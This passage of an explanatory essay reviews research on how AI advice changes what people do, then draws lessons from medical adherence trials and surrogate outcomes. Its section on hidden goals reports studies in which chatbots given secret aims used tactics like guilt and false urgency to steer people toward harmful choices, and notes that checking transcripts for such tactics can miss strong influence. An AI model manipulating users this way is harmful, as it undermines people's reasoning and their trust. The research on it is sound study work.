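In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, a poor track record did little to reduce an AI's influence. The 490 participants first asked the AI for help with ordinary problems, and it gave half of them useless answers. It told one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants who got useless answers rated the AI as much less trustworthy and said they would be less willing to follow it. Yet when the AI then gave reasonable-sounding advice about a dilemma, it changed their judgments as much as everyone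 else's. So a survey of trust, or even of willingness to follow advice, can be a poor measure of an assistant's influence. People who ignore past performance also lose one of the few clues they have to errors they can't spot themselves.

The evidence on confident wording is weaker because it comes from transcripts of an experiment that didn't vary the wording. Greubel and colleagues scored the advisers' messages in their fund experiment for confident, high-status language. Advisers who scored ten points higher on the 100-point index were about one percentage point more likely to get the investor to pick the promoted fund, a difference that could easily be noise. The human advisers sounded more confident on average than the chatbot but persuaded fewer people. Making a clear recommendation mattered far more, as advisers who made one were about 35 percentage points more likely to succeed. Both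 figures count a pick as a success whether the promoted fund was the better or the worse one, so neither suggests that these habits help people choose well.

### Personalisation and repeated conversations

An assistant that remembers its users might become more influential over time. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial from September 2026, followed 992 people who talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI kept no information between sessions, a second group's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a long survey about their personality, values and circumstances. After each session, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they would act on that day's advice. These ratings measure intention, and the researchers did not follow up to see what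 anyone did.

In the group without personalisation, ratings rose by about 0.08 points per session, or a third of a point by the fifth day. Repetition may not be the cause, because the topics also changed and there was no group with fewer sessions for comparison. In the first session listed in the paper, people were asked to describe an ideal relationship, and in the last they were asked to plan a difficult conversation, which is much easier to act on.

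Personalisation lowered the ratings at first, by 0.34 points for the group with conversation summaries and 0.39 for the group with profiles. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when an AI seems to know them before they have got to know it. However, there were no earlier conversations to summarise on the first day, so the summary group's AI differed from the unpersonalised AI only in having instructions about how to personalise. The profile group's AI had the same instructions, so their wording could account for most of the drop in both groups. By the fifth day, the profile group's drop had shrunk by about half.

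In the UK trial, by contrast, giving the chatbot personal information slightly raised the share of people who followed its advice. Both findings could be true, because the UK researchers asked people two to three weeks later what they had done, while the DeepMind researchers asked minutes after the chat what people intended to do. Someone might be irritated at first by an AI that seems to know too much, but still follow its suggestion later because it fits their life. The personal information also differed. The UK chatbot had people's answers about the area under discussion, whereas the DeepMind profiles covered politics, diet and hobbies, and the researchers set each day's topic.

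It's also possible that personalisation does very little and that the two trials measured small effects of other things. In political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added only 0.4 points to the change in opinion, far less than dense information did.

One result from the DeepMind trial suggests that personalisation may lead people to accept more good suggestions without accepting more bad ones. After the final session, participants listed uses for a paperclip and believed they would earn money for each one that was physically possible. They could ask the AI for ideas, some of which were impossible. People whose AI had received summaries of their conversations accepted on average about 0.5 more plausible ideas than the group without personalisation, but not detectably more impossible ones. Better reliance would look like this, but the result comes from an exploratory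 analysis, one of many, and an impossible use for a paperclip is easier to spot than bad advice about a marriage.

### Hidden goals and manipulation

An AI that has a goal the user doesn't know about, as the Bayreuth chatbot did, may resort to manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The researchers measured how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from whether it succeeds. For attempts, they counted the share of replies containing at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. For success, they checked whether people changed their beliefs and then acted on the change.

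The study involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who considered public policies, investments or food supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to the same model with the hidden goal, but it was instructed not to deceive and was not told to manipulate. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side. Participants could then act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. When they decided, they did not know that the petitions, charities and products were fictitious.

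On public policy, both versions of the AI changed more beliefs than the cards did and left more people willing to sign a petition, but had no detectable effect on donations. On investments, whether people talked to the AI or read the cards did affect how many staked bonus money on their choice, so whether a change in belief leads people to commit money depends on the subject.

Telling the model to manipulate people made no detectable difference to the results on public policy. Overall, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success. A developer who checked transcripts for guilt trips and false deadlines could therefore approve a model that strongly influences people through ordinary argument. The study does not show whether the people who were influenced ended up worse off, because neither side of a policy question was wrong and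 the researchers avoided causing real harm for ethical reasons.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included wrong answers, but all the decisions were hypothetical. The 233 participants rated four responses to a problem, one good and three harmful, before and after talking to an AI. In emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with someone close, people moved to a harmful response in 42% of cases when the AI had a hidden aim of steering them there, compared with 13% when it was trying to help. Giving the manipulative AI a list of established psychological tactics did not increase the share.

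In the financial scenarios, the manipulative AI moved people to a harmful product in about 60% of cases. People who talked to the helpful AI switched to the best product in only 32% of cases and to a harmful one in 28%, though the paper's abstract gives the second figure as 36%. Evidently, people don't always choose well after talking to an assistant that is meant to help them.

Participants were also poor judges of whether the AI had helped them. In the emotional scenarios, 86% of those who talked to the manipulative AI found it helpful, compared with 87% of those who talked to the AI meant to help them.

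## Why acting on AI advice may not improve outcomes

Advice can fail to help people even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. An assistant may lack a fact that would have changed its answer, or it may offer five suggestions and the user may pick the worst. A suggestion that helps one person may hurt another. People may also ask an assistant instead of a friend, and so miss the friend's company. The UK trial could not separate these possibilities, but other trials show each of them more clearly.

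### Facts lost in conversation

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if they were the patient at home. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which for most people meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

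When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they named one in 66–73% of cases, depending on the model. But fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the full-scenario test and the conversations, and by at least another 34 between the conversations and the final answers.

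The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

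The later loss has a different cause, which is that participants couldn't recognise the right answer among the model's suggestions. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who had one. The groups did equally well at choosing a course of action, which matters more to a patient, and about 43% of all their choices were right. The models alone chose the right course of action only 56% of the time, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong plan.

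Participants were role-playing, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. The models are also old, and newer ones know more. But the older models nearly always named conditions successfully when they had the full scenario, so a lack of medical knowledge explains little of the drop in success when people used them. Newer models would need to be better at asking questions and at making the most important possibility stand out. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well people would do, so developers can't easily check for these improvements without real users.

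### Advice that helps some people and hurts others

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 small business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food restaurants. They randomly gave half of them a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which typically answered a question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received a business training guide, but hardly anyone seems to have used it. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned it when describing changes to their business.

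Over the next two months, the assistant made no detectable difference to a combined score for revenue and profit (0.05 standard deviations, interval −0.06 to 0.16). But the score rose by 0.19 in the half of businesses that had been doing better before the trial and fell by 0.09 in the other half.

The paper's published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for weaker businesses and a possible gain of over 15% for stronger ones. The loss is better established than the gain. In the 2024 version, the interval for weaker businesses was −0.15 to −0.03, while the interval for stronger ones was −0.02 to 0.38, which includes zero.

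Stronger and weaker business owners asked the assistant similar questions and received similar advice. A program trained to tell the two groups apart by their messages did no better than guessing. The groups differed in which suggestions they acted on. Among weaker businesses, 39% of those without the assistant mentioned advertising or cutting prices, and the assistant raised that share by 12 percentage points. Both moves lose money if they don't bring in enough new customers. Stronger owners made changes that suited their own business. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* mentions a cybercafe that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

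This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and they did not randomise which suggestions people followed. Stronger owners may also have had more money to carry out good ideas. Still, owners in both groups described changes that reflected the advice they had received, so a developer who measured only whether people followed the assistant would not have noticed a problem.

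In earlier experiments on narrower tasks, such as writing messages to customers, AI helped the weakest workers most. In those tasks, people could use the AI's output more or less as it was. The Kenyan owners each received about two dozen suggestions on average and had to work out which ones suited their business.

People's results can also differ because they ask for advice differently. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had about 1,000 US adults write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people who did whatever GPT-5.2 recommended every year from age 22 to 89. For each year, the simulation drew a request written by someone of similar age, income and employment status and replaced its figures with the simulated person's own. A second model turned GPT-5.2's reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then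 drew that year's pay and investment returns at random.

Following the advice would bring most people closer to what economists' standard models recommend. Nearly everyone over 30 would have substantial savings, and more than 99% would own shares, mostly through diversified funds. The advice was weaker on setbacks. Simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending too sharply, even when they had savings.

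Average wealth at retirement was around 5% higher when the requests came from men, from people who knew more about finance or from people who had already used AI for financial advice. To find out why gender mattered, the researchers added a randomly chosen gender to requests that did not mention one. The model recommended putting different amounts into shares for men and women. The researchers estimated that two-thirds of this difference came from what men and women wrote, and one-third from the model answering the same request differently depending on the stated gender.

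These are differences in how much people gain, so they are less worrying than the losses in Kenya. Someone who would panic in a crash may also be right to own fewer shares, even if they end up with less wealth. The simulation assumed that people follow the advice exactly for a lifetime, so it can show how good the advice is but not how much real people would benefit from it.

### More use without better results

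Developers often add features to make people use an assistant more. In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) tested two such features in a seven-week trial of a diet chatbot with 81 people. All participants kept a food diary. The first group used a basic chatbot that sent them summaries of their diary from fixed templates. For the second group, a language model reworded the messages for variety. The third group got the reworded messages and could also ask a language model for support with problems such as eating under stress.

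In an earlier test, people preferred the reworded messages about 65% of the time. In the trial, the only clear effect on use was that the group with both features used the chatbot on more days than the basic group, with 5.1 days compared with 4.4 by the last week. Some of this difference may be because the chatbot offered the group with both features counselling every Friday.

Neither feature consistently improved people's diets or moods. Of 18 comparisons between groups on calories and nutrients, one was statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce. But with around 27 people per group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The counselling was also poor, because it relied on a small model that did not use the food diaries, and some participants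 found its advice generic or even counterproductive.

A larger trial tested Limbic Care, an app that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) through an AI chatbot. CBT teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that improve their mood. The researchers randomly assigned 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to the app or to a PDF workbook with the same exercises. Over six weeks, people opened the app 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes on it, compared with 3.9 times and 16 minutes for the workbook.

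Symptoms improved about equally in the two groups. Anxiety fell by 2.7 points on a 21-point scale with the app and by 3.5 with the workbook. Depression fell by 3.0 points on a 27-point scale with the app and by 2.8 with the workbook. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. The threefold rise in use amounted to only 45 extra minutes over six weeks, which may be too little to matter.

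In the app group, people who did more of the personalised sessions improved more, but they had chosen to do those sessions and may have been more motivated to begin with. The trial also had no untreated group, so the app and the workbook may both have helped, or neither may have.

### Time with AI instead of people

People who do not ask an assistant may ask someone they know instead. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites.

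Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and met others in person more often. They worked about as much as before. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. When the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, 8% of answers described turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Another 42% of answers reported little or no change.

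Giving up AI did not detectably improve people's mood or wider psychological well-being, so the benefit was narrow. It may also be smaller than it looks, because participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more connected. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could have made the groups less comparable. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for dropout, but could adjust only for differences they had measured.

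Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, although ChatGPT's usage data showed no significant difference in use between the two groups by then. People may have kept the social habits they had formed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links AI use to lower well-being through less contact with people, among users of the companion service Character.AI. But that study did not randomly assign participants, and only 37% of them completed the follow-up about a year later.

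An assistant that acts like a friend might take up more of people's time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, to create five versions of Llama 3.1. These ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager to bond. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version, which the participants talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

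In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder about ending their conversations, and their sadness grew faster with the warm versions. By the end, people who had talked to a warm version were more interested in future AI companionship. For 23% of all participants, attachment grew while enjoyment fell, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency.

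Warmth had no detectable effect on people's emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). The intervals rule out anything but a small effect over four weeks.

The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and this comparison bears more directly on advice. The personal group scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, a measure that included acting on the AI's advice, but found the conversations less helpful. After a month, their emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11). Some of the difference in reliance is to be expected, because discussing policy gives people less to act on.

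The personal conversations may not have done any harm. The researchers compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the AI only once. People who had discussed personal matters for a month had about the same emotional health as these people, and those who had discussed policy had slightly better emotional health. This is weak evidence because people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, but it suggests that the time spent on personal conversations would have been better spent on other conversations.

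### Trials that found a benefit

In the Mexican trial by Angelucci and colleagues, women's mental health improved, and most of the benefit lasted even though most of the women stopped using the app. The app, Mindsurf, combined an AI chatbot based on CBT with guided exercises and a mood diary. Of the women offered it, 82% used it in the first week, 36% in the eighth and 10% in the twenty-sixth. Total use averaged about four hours. The improvement was 0.30 standard deviations at one month and 0.25 at six months.

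Averaged over the follow-up surveys, 50% of the women with the app had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without it. The women with the app also slept about ten minutes longer a night and missed slightly less work. The app did not replace professional help, since they were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month. The researchers calculate that this extra therapy explains little of the improvement.

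A second random assignment tested whether more use would help more. After three months, some women kept only the mood diary, while others kept the full app for another three months. Longer access increased use by 39% but produced no further benefit. The women who improved most were not the heaviest users.

Almost all these results are self-reported by women who knew whether they had the app, so they may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. To test this, Angelucci and colleagues told a random subset of the women what the study was expected to find. This did not increase the measured benefit, which makes that explanation less likely.

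*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao et al., 2026) found smaller benefits among 486 US college students. Half received Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests short activities such as writing in a journal, complimenting someone or walking in nature, and the other half went on a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive emotions. They also became less lonely and felt more resilient than the others, but their depression, anxiety and stress did not detectably change.

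The evidence is weaker for Flourish than for Mindsurf. Six of about a dozen outcomes improved significantly faster with the app, but their p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for testing so many outcomes. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it. The researchers who recruited students and collected the data had no such ties.

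### What set the successful trials apart

The trials differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why some found a benefit and others did not.

| Trial | Participants | What the comparison group had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK trial of personal advice | General public | A chat about hobbies | No lasting difference in well-being |
| Limbic Care | Adults with anxiety or depression symptoms | A workbook with the same exercises | Similar improvement |
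| Li and colleagues | People keeping a food diary | A simpler chatbot | No consistent difference |
| Otis and colleagues | Small business owners | A guide that hardly anyone used | No average difference |
| Angelucci and colleagues | Women in distress | No app for six months | Better by about 0.3 standard deviations |
| Cachia and colleagues | Students | No app for six weeks | Small gains, symptoms unchanged |

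The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the pattern. In both trials that found a benefit, the comparison group was on a waiting list. Limbic Care and Mindsurf are both built around CBT, but researchers compared Limbic Care with a workbook containing the same exercises. If the Mexican women on the waiting list in the Mindsurf trial had received and used a workbook, the measured benefit might have been much smaller.

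Even then, the benefit would be real. A woman who can't afford therapy and would never open a workbook can only choose between the app and nothing, so a waiting list is the right comparison for her. A passive comparison group also doesn't guarantee a good result. The Kenyan owners without the assistant had little help either, and the assistant still made no difference on average.

Designing an app for mental health does not guarantee an advantage either. Limbic Care's users did no better than people with a workbook. The design may still matter, because a purpose-built app can lead people through exercises that have worked in therapy, while a general chatbot responds to whatever they bring up. Distress may matter too, which would fit the larger benefit in Mexico than among the students, but Limbic Care's users also had symptoms. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign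 people in distress to a purpose-built app, a general chatbot, a workbook or a waiting list.

Repeated practice is the most promising explanation for why the benefit in Mexico lasted. Women who had been offered the app kept up more of the habits it recommended, such as breathing exercises and regular sleep routines. In the researchers' analysis, changes in sleep and other healthy behaviour accounted for up to half of the improvement. The UK trial, by contrast, counted a single walk as much as a new daily habit. But no one randomised how much the Mexican women practised, and those who already felt better may have found it easier to keep going.

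## What medicine learned from raising adherence

The Mexican women who practised most may have been the ones who already felt better. Medical researchers met the same problem decades ago, when they compared patients who took their pills with patients who didn't. *A meta-analysis of the association between adherence to drug therapy and mortality* (Simpson, Eurich and colleagues, 2006) points out that much of the research on adherence had assumed that good adherence must go with good health. On that assumption, anything that gets people to take more of their medicine is a success. Trials in heart disease, where researchers can count deaths, gave them good reasons to stop assuming this.

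### People who took their placebo

The Coronary Drug Project was a trial of several drugs in 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. One of the drugs was clofibrate, which changes the level of fats in the blood. After five years, 18.2% of the men on clofibrate had died, compared with 19.4% of those on placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. But the men who took most of their clofibrate had done much better than those who did not. The researchers then made the same comparison among men on placebo. The death rates appear in James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, an article on a website about the history of medical trials:

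| | Died, of those who took at least 80% of their pills | Died, of those who took less |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

The difference in deaths between people who took their pills properly and those who didn't was even larger for the placebo than for clofibrate. Without that comparison, the first row would suggest that clofibrate saves the lives of people who take it properly.

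Researchers call this the healthy-adherer effect. People who take their pills reliably may also exercise, eat well and turn up for check-ups. Health can also affect adherence, because someone who becomes seriously ill or depressed may stop taking pills. The men in this trial had already shown that they were fairly reliable, since everyone first spent two months on placebo and only those who took at least 80% of it could join.

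The same pattern was stronger in a later trial of aspirin. Among people on placebo, 5.1% of those who adhered well died, compared with 22.0% of those who adhered poorly. Among people on aspirin, the figures were 6.1% and 21.9%.

Simpson and colleagues combined 21 studies with 46,847 participants. In the eight studies that had a placebo group, people who took their placebo faithfully had 44% lower odds of dying than people who did not (interval 26% to 57%). For drugs that other evidence had shown to be beneficial, faithful takers had 45% lower odds (38% to 51%). Comparing people who took a drug faithfully with people who didn't is therefore a poor way to find out whether the drug works, because the result is almost the same for a beneficial drug as for a placebo. These figures don't show that the beneficial drugs were useless, since the intervals leave room for them to have cut the odds of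 dying by a further quarter or so.

The evidence of harm was clearer. In two studies of drugs that raise the risk of death, the odds of dying were nearly three times as high for patients who adhered well as for those who adhered poorly. But there were only 53 deaths, so the confidence interval runs from almost no increase to an eightfold increase.

### Whether statistics can fix the comparison

In 1980, the Coronary Drug Project researchers adjusted for 40 characteristics measured at the start of the trial to account for differences between patients who followed treatment and patients who didn't. Among men on placebo, the difference in mortality between the two groups barely changed. Many researchers concluded that nobody can compare such groups fairly.

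In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2018), Murray and Hernán argue that that conclusion is too strong. In 2016 they reanalysed the placebo group with newer methods that also adjusted for changes in each man's health and habits during the trial. The difference in deaths fell from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5 (interval −2.1 to 7.0). Their 2018 analysis used a more natural definition of adherence and gave estimates between −0.7 and 4.5 points, depending on the model. Those estimates have intervals of about ten points either side, so the 2016 result is more informative.

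This is good evidence that adjustment can sometimes work, but it took a lot of data. Murray and Hernán had 39 characteristics for each man at the start, plus new measurements of most of them every four months for five years. Even a long list of starting characteristics may not be enough. *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy*, by Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman, reports that in the Women's Health Initiative, a large trial of hormone therapy, women who took their placebo reliably were less likely to die or break a hip, and an analysis of 800 risk factors could not explain why. A developer with a chat transcript and one follow-up questionnaire has much less data to adjust with than either team had.

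In the UK trial of personal advice, the people who talked about hobbies were close to a placebo group. Those in that group who followed advice also improved more than those who didn't, so the improvement among people who followed personal advice is weak evidence that the advice itself worked.

### Making heart drugs free

To learn whether raising adherence improves health, researchers need to measure the effect of offering patients something meant to raise it. Two large American trials did this by removing the copayment, the part of a drug's price that the patient pays.

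The MI FREEE trial covered 5,855 people who had recently left hospital after a heart attack. The researchers randomly assigned the sponsors of their insurance plans to provide full or usual coverage of statins, beta-blockers and two related types of blood-pressure drug. The American College of Cardiology's *Full Coverage for Preventive Medications After Myocardial Infarction* (2011) summarises the results. Wang, Kaltenbach and colleagues' *Effect of Medication Co-payment Vouchers on P2Y12 Inhibitor Use* (2019) reports ARTEMIS, a trial of 11,001 heart attack patients at 301 hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned each hospital to give its patients either a year of vouchers for a drug that prevents blood clots or no vouchers.

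| | MI FREEE | ARTEMIS |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence at the usual price | 36–49%, depending on the drug | 83.8% still taking the drug after a year |
| Adherence with free drugs | 4–6 points higher | 87.0% |
| Main clinical outcome | First major vascular event, or a procedure to restore blood flow | Death, another heart attack or a stroke |
| Rate at the usual price | 18.8 per 100 person-years | 10.6% within a year |
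| Rate with free drugs | 17.6 per 100 person-years | 10.2% within a year |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | 0.93 (0.82–1.04) | 1.07 (0.93–1.25), adjusted |

The hazard ratio is the rate of events with free drugs divided by the rate without them, so a ratio below 1 means events were less frequent with free drugs. Adherence clearly rose in both trials, but the main clinical outcome did not clearly improve in either.

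MI FREEE's secondary results were more encouraging. The rate of first major vascular events, excluding the procedures, was 14% lower with free drugs (interval 1% to 26%). *Opportunities for improving use of evidence‐based therapy* reports that strokes were 31% less common. Patients also spent about a quarter less of their own money on care, a benefit to them whatever happened to their heart, while total spending did not detectably change.

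The American College of Cardiology's *Post-Myocardial Infarction Free Rx Event and Economic Evaluation* (2011) gives some possible reasons why the main result fell short. Patients entered the trial about a month and a half after leaving hospital, and the free drugs did not include clopidogrel, a common clot-preventing drug. The trial also excluded people over 65, who are at higher risk and might have gained more.

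A simpler reason is that adherence rose by only about five points. Suppose, for illustration, that taking these drugs as prescribed cuts the rate of events by 30%. Raising adherence by 5.4 points would then lower the rate across the whole group by about 0.054 × 0.30, or a little under 2%. MI FREEE's interval runs from an 18% fall to a 4% rise, so the trial had almost no chance of detecting an effect that small. It would have needed at least 70 times as many patients, so its failure to detect a benefit is weak evidence against the drugs. The secondary results look too good by the same arithmetic, since a 14% fall in major events is several times what the extra adherence should have produced. Perhaps free drugs mainly changed the behaviour of people at unusually high risk, or having more money helped patients in other ways, but luck probably played a part.

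ARTEMIS is harder to interpret because the vouchers changed both which drug doctors prescribed and how long patients kept taking it. Doctors prescribed ticagrelor, the more potent and expensive of the two drugs, to 60% of patients at voucher hospitals and 32% at the others, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Affordability and Real-World Antiplatelet Treatment Effectiveness After Myocardial Infarction Study* (2018). More than a quarter of the patients at voucher hospitals never used the voucher.

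ARTEMIS also suggests how far to trust people's own accounts of what they did. Among 8,373 patients with both self-reports and pharmacy records, 15% said they had stopped taking the drug for a month or more, while pharmacy records suggested that 48% had. The pharmacy records were wrong about some people too, so the truth is probably somewhere in between. Patients' overstatement of their adherence made the vouchers' effect look smaller. The vouchers raised adherence by about three points on patients' own accounts and nine points on pharmacy records. If many people in both groups wrongly say they kept going, the two groups look more alike than they are. The UK trial also relied on self-report, so its difference of 16 points in following advice could as easily be too low as too high.

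### What 182 trials add up to

The results of two trials could be due to chance. *Ways to help people follow prescribed medicines*, a 2014 review by Nieuwlaat and colleagues, covered 182 randomised trials of ways to raise adherence. It was produced for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. Each trial had to measure both adherence and a clinical outcome and follow at least 80% of its patients to the end. The reviewers thought the treatments, patients and methods varied too much to average the results, and concentrated instead on the 17 trials with the lowest risk of bias.

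Five of the 17 improved both adherence and health. According to National Elf Service's *We don't know how to improve medicine adherence, says new Cochrane review*, three improved only adherence, one improved only health and eight improved neither.

Of the eight trials that raised adherence, five also improved health. The usual summary, five out of 17, makes the link between adherence and health look weaker because it includes the nine trials that didn't raise adherence. Trials more often failed because patients took no more of their medicine than before, despite counselling, daily support and help from their families. The pattern was similar in an earlier edition of the review, *Interventions for enhancing medication adherence*, where 36 of 83 interventions for long-term treatments raised adherence and 25 improved at least one health outcome. The figure of 25 is somewhat generous, since a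 trial that measures several outcomes has several chances to find an improvement.

Cochrane has not updated the review since 2014, and newer research has not settled which methods work. *Improving medication adherence in the community* examined 15 later or narrower reviews for effective methods and rated the quality of all 15 "critically low".

AI assistants seem to change behaviour more easily. Months of support from pharmacists often failed to change what patients did, whereas a single chat in the UK trial raised the share of people who said they had acted on advice. The two results are not directly comparable, because going for a walk once is easier than taking a pill every day for a year. But if assistants can easily change what people do, whether people benefit depends mostly on how good the advice is.

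### Fewer extra heartbeats and more deaths

Adherence is a surrogate outcome. Doctors use others, such as blood pressure, cholesterol and bone density, because these respond to treatment long before anyone has a heart attack or breaks a hip. The best-known case of a misleading surrogate comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and they are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these extra beats, so there was reason to hope they would also prevent sudden deaths, but the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) acknowledged that nobody knew whether they did.

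The CAST researchers first gave patients the drugs openly, to find those whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. Only those patients entered the randomised part, so the surrogate had already improved in all of them. The researchers assigned 1,498 of these patients to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 people on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

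Many of the extra deaths were from disturbed heart rhythm, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent. The abstract on the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* reports 43 such deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Chest pain, fainting and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. A doctor following one patient on flecainide would therefore have seen a steadier heartbeat and no sign that the drug was doing harm. Only people who could compare deaths between the two groups could see the harm, and they stopped both drugs in April 1989.

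Suppressing extra heartbeats doesn't necessarily prevent sudden death, even though they predict it. They may be a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, and a drug that suppresses them can also have other, dangerous effects. CAST could not establish exactly how the drugs killed people.

Other surrogates have failed less dramatically. Scialli and colleagues mention sodium fluoride, which makes bones denser without reducing fractures. They also describe the ACCORD trial in people with type 2 diabetes, where intensive treatment lowered blood sugar but raised the death rate by 22% (interval 1% to 46%). In a similar trial called ADVANCE, intensive treatment made no difference to deaths but did reduce kidney disease, so the same surrogate can be a fair guide to one outcome but not another.

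### How advice to do a good thing can do harm

The CAST drugs were themselves dangerous, but advice can lower the average outcome even when the recommended action is good for most people and the conversation has no effect of its own. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. An intervention improves the surrogate, and the surrogate is good for people on average, but the intervention still leaves them worse off.

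Suppose an assistant advises 100 people to take an action. The action would lower wellbeing by one point for 20 of them and raise it by one point for the other 80. Without the advice, half of the 80 would act and none of the 20 would. The advice persuades all 20 people whom the action harms and doesn't change what the other 80 do.

| | The 20 whom the action harms | The 80 whom it helps | All 100 |
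|---|---|---|---|
| Number acting without advice | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Number acting with advice | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total points without advice | 0 | +40 | +40 |
| Total points with advice | −20 | +40 | +20 |

The advice raises the share of people who act from 40% to 60%, and lowers the average outcome from 0.4 points to 0.2.

Most of the usual checks would miss this. If researchers ran a trial of the action itself, making a random half of people do it and stopping the other half, they would find an average gain of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points. If they compared only people who received the advice, they would find that those who acted were better off than those who did not by 20 ÷ 60, or about 0.33 points. Both results are correct, but neither measures the effect on the only people the advice affected, the 20 who changed what they did and each lost a point. A trial that randomly assigned the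 advice would detect the loss.

The example is extreme, since real advice would probably persuade some of the people it could help. If the assistant also persuaded 20 of the 40 people who would benefit but weren't yet acting, the share of people acting would double from 40% to 80%, but the average outcome would not change.

In practice, advice may reach the wrong people, because those who stand to gain most from doing something have often worked that out and done it already. If an assistant advises people to get back in touch with an estranged parent, many of those who could have a good relationship with that parent will have called years ago, and some of those who haven't called have a good reason. The price cuts among weaker businesses in the Kenyan trial may be another example. These examples don't show that the paradox is common, but data on how many people follow advice can't rule it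 out, however much is collected.

### What transfers to AI advice

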